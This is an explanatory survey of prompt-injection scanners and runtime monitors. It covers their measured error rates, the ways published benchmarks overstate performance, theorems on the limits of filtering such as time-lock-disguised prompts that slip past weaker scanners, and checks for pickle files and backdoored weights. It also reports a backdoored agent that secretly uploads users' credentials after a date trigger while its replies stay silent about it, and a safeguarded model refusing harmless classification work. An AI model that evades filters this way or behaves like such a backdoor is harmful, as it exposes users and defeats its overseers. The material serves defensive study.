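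*m*² + *ρ* · *m* · (1 − *m*)

where *m* is each scanner's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6%, ten times the independent figure. Two classifiers trained on the same public datasets probably share many of their misses.

Using two scanners also raises more false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless items, together they could flag up to 2%. The company could instead act only when both scanners flag an item. In the million-item example, with independent errors, that would leave 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 47%. But it would miss ten attacks instead of five. The false alarms may not be independent either, because a security newsletter that quotes an injection could easily trigger both scanners.

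Chen and colleagues measured how often a scanner misses the same attack in different formats. They had GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, check each page in three formats: HTML code, simplified text and the outline that screen readers use. It caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when a flag in any format counted. If the misses had been independent, its error rates in each format imply that about 3% of attacks would have got past all three checks, but 12.3% did.

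The errors of a scanner and the model behind it may be more independent. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), 39% to 44% of the attacks that two production detectors missed worked on the target models, compared with 37% to 46% of the attacks they caught. Multiplying the two rates is therefore reasonable. If a scanner misses 60% of attacks and the model obeys 40%, about 24% succeed. But the detectors were no better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that didn't, and they missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

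### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. By March 2025, the team had run 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks through each platform with every filter at its strictest setting. The last column of the table applies each platform's error rates to the million-item example.

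| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Share of alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 0.07% |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Mathematics questions made up 95 of Platform 3's false alarms. All three platforms wrongly blocked at least one request to review ordinary code. Customers could choose milder settings than Unit 42 did. The test covered only what users type, not instructions hidden in retrieved content.

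Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested small open classifiers on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables containing hidden instructions, along with 11,248 harmless prompts. The results depended heavily on the type of content. Sentinel caught 82% of the hidden instructions in emails but only 2% of those in tables. PIGuard was the only classifier that did well on both, catching 96% in emails and 94% in tables.

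PIGuard's precision was 79% on emails and 88% on tables, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in both tests. Its precision was higher on tables only because that test had twice as many attacks for the same number of harmless prompts. In the million-item example, PIGuard would raise about 250,000 false alarms a day. The harmless items were general chat prompts, not emails, so this estimate may be too high for an email assistant, and the test doesn't measure how many genuine emails PIGuard would block.

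Mozilla.ai also had a language model, FlowJudge, decide whether an agent's tool calls were correct. Over three runs, its overall scores barely changed, but its individual verdicts often did. Cohen's kappa between runs was about 0.26, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. A judge this inconsistent may block an attack on the first attempt and let it through on the second.

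*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to reduce false alarms by separating instructions that conflict with the user's task from instructions that support it. For instance, a grammar tool may tell a writing assistant to "use active voice", which is an instruction but not an attack. The detector uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token in the new text draws on each token of the user's request. It then classifies the text as containing conflicting instructions, supporting instructions or no instructions.

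One study compared its researchers' own detector with five others on tool results from eight kinds of application, such as shopping and messaging. The researchers' detector had error rates of 1% or less in every kind. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the application. DataSentinel, a trained detector from an earlier research project, flagged 48% of harmless results in entertainment applications. In shopping applications it flagged no harmless results but missed 27% of attacks. The best of the other five detectors flagged at most 3% of harmless results and missed at most 17% of attacks.

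Jia and colleagues built the test around harmless instructions, which put the other detectors at a disadvantage because most of them treat any instruction as suspicious. They also used GPT-4o to write the test material, which may be more uniform than real traffic. In one part of an outside benchmark, where user requests conflicted with the developer's rules, the better version of their detector flagged 3% of harmless inputs and missed 4% of attacks. It made almost no errors on the benchmark's tool results.

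BrowseSafe++ is closer to real use because 32,187 of its 38,675 pairs of web pages contain injections from live websites. The pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models. It caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but flagged about 14% of harmless pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught fewer attacks, about 80%, but flagged only 4% of harmless pages.

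Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, also trained a small detector on part of the collection. On HTML pages, it caught 98% of attacks and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, but it flagged 7.4% of harmless pages when the same pages were in simplified text. These results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the training and test pages came from the same collection, and a real injection could enter that collection only if the agent's classifier or a pattern rule had already detected it.

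System cards, which AI companies publish with new models, sometimes give attack success rates with and without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut attackers' success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Changes to the model itself have made a bigger difference. In the same kind of test without safeguards, single attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 0.4% of the time, roughly a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

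What a scanner adds becomes harder to measure as models improve. In a browser test without safeguards, Mythos Preview had one failure in 148. That result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%, so a test of this size could not show whether a scanner had helped.

### Why published results look better than real performance

The mix of attacks and harmless items can make a poor scanner look good. Many papers report a single score called F1:

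F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Because F1 includes precision, it rises with the share of attacks in the test set. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluated a detector for the company Constellation Network on 16 public test sets, and its figures imply that about 73% of the samples were attacks. A scanner that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 84% on these test sets, but 0.02% in the million-item example.

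Researchers can also tune the threshold separately for each test set, whereas a deployed scanner usually has to use one threshold for everything. Shire and Kim show the effect on a detector from the company ProtectAI, which had an F1 of 0.90 on their main test at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.002, the best value for that test, raised F1 to 0.93. The change also raised the false alarm rate on harmless text about security from 22% to 32%, which the main test's F1 does not reflect.

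Some vendors publish a detection rate without a false positive rate. A detection rate alone means little, because any scanner can reach 100% by flagging everything. Goehausen and Sousa had this problem when they compared their detector with Lakera Guard, a commercial rival. Lakera had published no false positive rate for three test sets, so they assumed 1%. Where a rival had published one, they adjusted their own detector's threshold to match it. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the test data slightly inflates their detector's results.

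Small test sets cannot confirm low false positive rates. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1%, but one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate above 5%. Even if a scanner raises no false alarms on *n* harmless items, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Jia and colleagues had about 400 harmless tool results for each kind of application, so a scanner with no false alarms on them could still have a rate of 0.75%, or 7,500 false alarms a day in the example. To show that a scanner flags no more than one harmless item in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

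Another weakness of public test sets is that developers may have trained on them or on very similar text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen for harmful requests. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. The drop could be due to training on the public prompts, or to the new prompts being harder, since many presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Young acknowledges being unable to tell from the data which explanation is right.

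Shire and Kim found a similar problem with false alarms. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test but blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public collections. It also blocked 48% of a set of harmless prompts they wrote themselves. After they retrained it with 419 extra harmless examples in the style of their own set, false alarms fell to 0.1% on that set but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. Testing only on their own set would not have shown that the problem remained.

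Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem either. The detector scored about a third of the harmless prompts in the two sets at 0.9 or higher, in the same range as the most obvious attacks. No threshold reduced false alarms on the public prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than static tests suggest. Against the seven agents that Chen and colleagues attacked, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, while adapted ones succeeded on 31% to 95%. Some of the filings to NIST that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed cited success rates above 90%.

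### Alert fatigue and delay

False alarms take a lot of staff time when a person has to check them. At two minutes each, the 10,094 daily alerts in the example would keep 42 people busy for a full working day, and they would find 95 attacks. Under that load, people tend to stop looking carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. Goehausen and Sousa set a limit of 1% false positives, saying operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above that rate. They cite no evidence for the figure, and a single percentage is unlikely to suit everyone, because at 1% someone who receives 50 emails a day would see a false alarm every other day, while the company in the example would have 10,000 a day.

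False positives are a bigger problem for agents because a single task can involve many checks. A scanner that examines every tool call and every result in a 12-step task makes 24 checks. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, it would interrupt 21% of harmless tasks at least once. At 0.1%, it would interrupt 2.4%. OpenAI's check takes a median of 1.5 seconds with its default model, and at that speed 24 checks would add 36 seconds to the task.

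More accurate scanners can be much more expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 pages at $0.18 for their small detector and between $18.95 and $180.61 for the leading general-purpose models. At those rates, checking a million pages a day would cost $180 a day with the small detector and at least $18,950 with the general-purpose models.

False positives can also make a product worse at ordinary work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse that pass some requests to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, these safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. A later version, Fable 5.1, refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages in BrowseSafe++, including many harmless ones.

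How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what they do with flagged content. Developers who only add a warning to it can tolerate much lower precision than those who block it or send every alert to a person.

### The case for scanners

Supporters of scanners argue that a control can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it, because most attackers are not skilled. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data. Searching for known phrases makes injections look more uniform than they are, but Google also found little sophistication in injections on the public web. Many were pranks, experiments or attempts to promote a business, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. A cheap scanner can stop many of these unsophisticated injections.

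Scanners also make a successful attack take more effort. If a scanner misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to get one past it. Each failed attempt may alert the defender, who can block the sender or study the method. The extra effort and risk could make a mass campaign unprofitable if it gains little from each victim. They matter less to an attacker who is after one valuable target and can first test attacks on their own copy of the scanner.

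This argument is strongest while attacks are crude and expensive to develop, but Google doubts they will stay that way. It counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI.

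## What has been proved about the limits of scanners and monitors

Error rates measured on particular scanners don't show whether a better scanner could avoid mistakes altogether. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. The answer depends on the rule the scanner has to enforce, and a monitor can perfectly enforce some rules that no scanner can.

### When a perfect scanner exists

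*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies a scanner that checks a model's output before anyone uses it. The model receives a prompt *u* and a seed *r*, which fixes its random choices, and produces the output *G*(*u*, *r*). The policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs. The scanner is a program *F* that always finishes. It receives the prompt and an output *w*, and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it.

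They define three properties, which must hold for every prompt and every output that the model can produce in response:

- A scanner is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so *F*(*u*, *w*) = 1 whenever *w* is in *B*.
- A scanner is permissive if it passes every permitted output, so *F*(*u*, *w*) = 0 whenever *w* is not in *B*.
- A scanner is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

Each of the first two properties is easy to achieve alone, because a scanner that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. An exact scanner would have a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, whatever the model produced.

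The theorem has one premise about the model, which is that it can produce every finite string of characters, given a suitable prompt and seed. It also relies on the idea of a decidable policy. A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any string, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the string is forbidden. Theorem 1 is then:

an exact scanner exists ⇔ *B* is decidable

If *B* is undecidable, every scanner gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. Every sound scanner blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and every permissive scanner passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

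To prove this, first suppose that an algorithm decides *B*. A developer can then use it as an exact scanner. For the other direction, suppose that a developer has an exact scanner and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. The scanner's verdict is only guaranteed for a prompt that can lead to *w*, so the developer tries pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order until *G*(*u*, *r*) = *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce every string. The developer then gives the scanner the prompt *u* and the string *w*, and the verdict shows whether *w* is forbidden. The search and the scanner together are therefore an algorithm that decides *B*.

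When no algorithm decides *B*, this procedure must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected program would decide *B*.

The theorem covers any scanner that is a program, including a language model acting as a judge. Adding randomness doesn't help. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, then for every randomised scanner there is some output that it misjudges with a probability of at least one half.

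The same reasoning applies to a scanner for incoming email, since a sender can write any string. If the policy depends on who sent the message or what the user requested, the string has to include that information too.

### A banned phrase and a program that deletes files

A policy that blocks any output containing the phrase "wire the money today" is decidable. A program can read the text once and report whether the phrase occurs, so an exact scanner exists. But the scanner is exact only for the policy as written, so it allows "Send the funds this afternoon", which the developer would probably also want to block.

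"This program would delete files if someone ran it" is undecidable from the program's text. The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose that a scanner could always tell whether a program would delete a file. Take any program *e* and write a new program *f*(*e*) that first simulates *e* without performing any outside action, and then deletes a file if the simulation ends. It follows that

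*f*(*e*) deletes a file ⇔ *e* stops

The scanner's verdict on *f*(*e*) would therefore show whether *e* stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Amer and colleagues extend this impossibility result to any policy that depends only on the actions a program performs, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. Their result is a version of Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953.

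A tester can confirm that a program deletes files by running it in isolation until it does. But a program that has run for a week without deleting anything may still delete files tomorrow. Although such a test will eventually expose every harmful program, no procedure can identify every safe one.

Developers can avoid the problem by narrowing the question. Whether a program deletes a file within its first million steps is decidable, because a tester can run it for that many steps. Developers can also build a scanner that accepts only programs from a restricted family, such as those whose code shows the longest they could run. Such a scanner can be sound, but it has to reject many harmless programs outside that family.

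The theorem does not carry over directly to prompt injection, even though an injected message is harmful because of what the agent does after reading it. Amer and colleagues prove that no scanner is exact for messages to a recipient that would carry out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, but they caution that an agent that reads documents is not such a recipient. They also caution that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

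### Why a monitor can do better

Formally, a scanner has to assess a whole program from its text before the program runs, whereas a monitor only has to assess the next action while the program is running.

Let *s* be the sequence of actions so far and *a* the action that the program is about to take. The monitor *μ* stops the program if *μ*(*sa*) = 1 and lets the action proceed if *μ*(*sa*) = 0. The policy is a set called Bad, which contains the forbidden finite sequences of actions. Once a sequence is in Bad, every continuation of it is too, because later good behaviour can't undo a violation. A monitor is sound if it stops every action that would turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. It is permissive if it never stops a program whose sequence is still permitted, and exact if it is both. Theorem 2 mirrors Theorem 1:

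an exact monitor exists ⇔ Bad is decidable

For a ban on deleting files, Bad contains every sequence that includes a delete request. This set is decidable because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is a delete request. It refuses those requests and allows every other action. The halting problem doesn't arise because the monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever make such a request.

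Rules that depend on earlier actions can also be decidable. For example, a monitor for the email assistant could count deletions and block any after the fiftieth, or block all email to outside addresses once the assistant has opened the folder of bank statements.

The guarantee holds only if somebody can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action, which is hard to arrange in practice. A monitor also has no advantage over a scanner when the harm lies in the content of a single action. For example, a rule might say that the assistant must never email anyone a program that would delete files. Sending email is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to determine whether the attachment would delete files before the email is sent, which is the same undecidable problem that the scanner faces. A monitor on the recipient's computer could still block the deletion.

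In a result cited by Amer and colleagues, Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that a program breaks at some definite point. "The assistant eventually answers every invitation" is not a safety property, because however long an invitation has waited, the assistant might still answer it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use tools, notes that monitors able to suppress actions and reinsert them later can enforce a larger class of rules.

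A monitor that enforces rules exactly will also enforce a badly written rule. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents that helps developers find such mistakes. Its test policy has 24 rules and many lists of allowed items and exceptions, so errors are easy to make. The developer specifies a starting state and a bad state, such as a secret having left the system. A language model then tries either to prove that no sequence of actions allowed by the policy leads from the first to the second, or to find a sequence that does. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, so the developer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. The proof covers only the rules and the actions they describe, so it offers no protection against an action that the engine never observes.

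### Scanners that use much less computation than the model

Theorem 1 ignores running time. An exact scanner might exist for a policy but take a thousand years to check one email. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers scanners that have to be much faster than the model they protect. Its main theorem shows that for some models, no such scanner can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones. A revised version appeared at a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

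It rests on a cryptographic assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long, fixed series of steps to solve. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The best-known example is to calculate

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to start from *r* and square the result *t* times in a row. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, but decades of experience support the assumption.

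The theorem has three further premises. Ordinary prompts must vary enough for a disguised prompt to pass as one of them. Harmful prompts must be rare among all possible prompts, so that ordinary users don't write them by accident. The scanner must work from outside the model, without access to its internal calculations.

Let *G* be a generator of ordinary prompts and *M* a model that takes about *t* steps to produce each token. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a second generator *G*′ and a modified model *M*′ such that, for every harmful prompt *m*:

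1. *M*′ responds to the disguised prompt *G*′(*m*) almost exactly as *M* responds to *m*.
2. *M*′ and *M* behave identically on nearly all ordinary prompts.
3. For some fixed ε between 0 and 1, no scanner whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε can distinguish disguised prompts from ordinary ones with more than a small advantage over guessing.

In the proof, an attacker hides the harmful prompt behind a time-lock puzzle, inside text that looks like an ordinary user's request. The modified model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction. The scanner doesn't have enough time to solve it, so it can't block the disguised prompts without blocking ordinary ones at nearly the same rate.

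*M*′ is specially built to search for such puzzles and follow the instructions they contain. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a scanner that needs little computation will make any model safe, whatever is inside it. It does not show that attackers can jailbreak any given model already in use, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make explicit in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course where Gluch presented the proof. The guarantee would matter most to someone using a model from a supplier they don't trust, because such a model could contain a backdoor.

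"Much faster" is also a strict condition. If *t* were a trillion steps and ε were one half, *t*^ε would be a million steps. A scanner that used a hundredth of the model's computation would take ten billion steps, far more than the theorem covers. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 is far smaller than leading models. That supports their claim that scanners are usually weaker than models, but it doesn't show that Llama Guard 4 falls within the theorem's limit.

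They conclude from these results that companies must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that a scanner with equal resources would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might fool an equally powerful scanner too, and that its developer would face the same problem of making it trustworthy. If it were trustworthy, the company could use it in place of the original model.

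The theorem also does not rule out some defences that need less computation. One is a probe, which reads the model's own activations and so is not an outside scanner. The modified model has to recover the hidden instruction somewhere in its calculations, and a probe might find it there, though the proof does not guarantee this. Another is a scanner on the output, which might catch the model's answer because in this construction the answer is openly harmful.

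Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output scanners, which holds even if the scanner uses more computation than the model. It additionally requires a measure of harm that neither the model nor the scanner can consult, and that may take far longer to evaluate than either of them can run. The modified model's outputs look ordinary to the scanner but are harmful by this measure. Their informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem concerns harm that becomes apparent only later, so it has little bearing on a scam letter that any careful reader would recognise.

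Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, for example, the scanner can use far more computation than the model and still fail, as long as it can't break the encryption.

Later work on filters with limited resources adds measurements but proves no stronger limit. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) considers a filter that can query the model at most *q* times per prompt before choosing an answer. It argues, with proof sketches, that some harmful answers will always get through if training has made them less likely but not impossible. This can hold only if the filter must return one of the model's answers, because a filter that may refuse can block every harmful answer by refusing everything.

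In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, more queries helped at first and then made little difference, a pattern they describe as a "harm floor". With the simplest filter, the share of a small Llama model's answers labelled harmful fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

The levelling off probably reflects the filters tested more than a limit on all filters. If each answer independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful only about once in a million prompts, so a filter that recognised harm perfectly would almost always have a harmless answer to choose. The filters tested chose answers using keywords and other simple signals, and the harm labels also came from keywords, not human reviewers. Some prompts may also have drawn a harmful answer nearly every time, in which case more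 samples would not have helped.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

The broadest claim is that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Vassilev (2026), a scientist at NIST, argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in the May issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. His argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some true statements unprovable.

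Vassilev begins with a policy Π that forbids a set Γ of prompts. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. He then defines a checker *C*, which examines a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 exactly when *p* proves *T*. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement *T* such that

*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let *x* be a forbidden prompt, and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

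A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some *x*, then output that *x* and stop. Its code has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs *x*, which the accepted proof says cannot exist. So it never stops, and the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

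Vassilev's theorem shows that a checker can't prove certain facts about the length of the shortest program that outputs a forbidden prompt. A scanner can block a prompt without computing that length, so the theorem doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt that contains a certain phrase. The theorem applies to this policy because it forbids infinitely many prompts, yet a simple search for the phrase catches all of them.

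The argument is missing the premise that the policy is undecidable. With that premise, Theorem 1 supports a similar conclusion, that any scanner for such a policy either misses some forbidden text or blocks some permitted text. Vassilev also gives a version of his theorem for models that accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The gap is more obvious there, because a complete list of forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect scanner, though nobody could compile it.

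His informal argument about language is more convincing. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not reveal which. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity in practically unlimited ways. This is good reason to expect guardrails to fail sometimes, but it doesn't prove that they must.

NIST presented the paper in June 2026 as support for replacing one-off security checks with continual work. Vassilev recommends that organisations employ testers to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, update guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

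This advice is sensible even without the theorem, because attackers who adapt to a defence often get past it in tests. For the email assistant, it might mean testing the scanner with new injections every week, capping the number of messages the assistant can send in an hour, and keeping deleted mail recoverable for a month. Vassilev's proof gives neither attackers nor defenders a method for finding a successful prompt. Whether updates increase the attacker's work faster than the defender's has to be measured.

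### Error rates, length limits and attackers

Theorems of this kind prove that errors exist but set no minimum on how often they happen. Amer and colleagues show this by construction. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of outputs has a total probability of more than 1 − δ. A scanner with a correct list of the permitted outputs in that set can pass those and block everything else. It then never passes a forbidden output, and the chance that it blocks a permitted one is less than δ. This works even for an undecidable policy, though the scanner then makes infinitely many errors, all on outputs with a total probability below δ. The difficulty is compiling the list, because no single algorithm can do it for every finite set when the policy is undecidable.

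Real models also stop at a maximum output length, so they don't meet the premise that every finite string is possible. Their possible outputs are finite in number, and a table with a verdict for each would be an exact scanner. But there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, far too many to list in a table. The theorems don't rule out a more compact exact scanner for a particular system. Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce a correct scanner for every length limit it is given.

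A low average error rate offers limited comfort when an attacker chooses the inputs. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the scanner, and λ the smallest loss that this would cause. Then

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the scanner is almost never wrong on ordinary traffic. None of these three numbers comes from the theorems, so developers have to estimate them from tests and incidents.

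Amer and colleagues therefore advise against requirements such as "the system must never output X" when the definition of X depends on meaning or effect. They prefer requirements that state a tolerated error rate and describe the expected use and attacker. They also want developers to count the harm from blocking too much, since a scanner may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs.

These results are a reason to control actions rather than judge text in advance when a requirement must hold without exception. A developer can guarantee that the email assistant never writes to an address outside the approved list, if all its mail passes through the monitor. For a rule that the assistant must never send anything misleading, the developer can only report an error rate and the conditions under which they measured it.

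## Scanning model files, skills and tools before they are used

The developer of an email assistant writes only some of its parts. The model may come from a public library, a calendar skill from a marketplace and the search tool from another company. Each part runs as a program, reaches the model as text, or both, so a bad part can cause harm even if no stranger sends a malicious email. Scanners can check the parts before they are used, but as the previous section explained, no scanner can always determine from a program's text what the program will do. Scanners therefore look for warning signs or try the part out somewhere safe.

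### Model files that run code

A model file stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some formats can also store code. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include a call to almost any function on the computer. Loading the file runs the instructions, so a malicious file can take over the developer's machine before the model is used. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code to execute.

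A scanner can inspect a pickle file without loading it by reading its instructions and comparing them with lists of permitted and dangerous operations. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a paper on how attackers evade such checks, reports that Hugging Face, a large public library of models, scans uploads this way. The paper describes such lists as inherently incomplete. A list of dangerous operations misses any that nobody has thought to add, while a short list of permitted ones blocks harmless models that need something unusual. Researchers have found many malicious repositories on Hugging Face, but the number found doesn't show what share of models is malicious.

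Accepting only model file formats that store numbers removes the risk of malicious code in the file without scanning, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware in a model file as a job for ordinary security tools, and a backdoor in the weights as a separate, subtler problem.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it by the probability of an output *y* given an input *x*:

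*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and *p*_b(*y* | *x*) otherwise

where *p*_b is the normal behaviour and *p*ₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for agents by training small open models to work normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, the models added a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. Their replies mentioned only the work the user had asked for. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish these models from harmless ones trained in the same way.

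Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs only the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gives the model just the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, many of which repeat training examples that include the trigger. It then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. It also shows up in the model's attention pattern, where the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger's tokens. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

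Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false positive rate could still be about 20%. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour. The researchers wrote one for repeated sentences and one for insecure code, so detecting a model that secretly uploads credentials would require another. They also concentrated on fixed-phrase triggers, but an attacker can use a topic or a situation instead.

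Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, but their method doesn't depend on it. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the copy learns only the normal behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore clues to the trigger.

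Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the rankings from 0 to 1. For a model that reacted to gushing messages about Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for random order. For a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, it scored 0.40 compared with 0.17, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method gives a person a list of topics to investigate but does not establish whether the model has a trigger.

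Auditors have more evidence when they trust the original model and doubt only a later version, because they can compare the two. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compares the two sets of weights and lists the words that the changes affect most. A language model then reads this list with a short statement of the update's intended purpose. In tests on versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, the language model flagged 40 of 47 updates that secretly redirected web requests and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only one of the 47 when the statement described the redirection as intended.

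The same method found none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often use instead of retraining a whole model. When given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test against an attacker who knew about the method.

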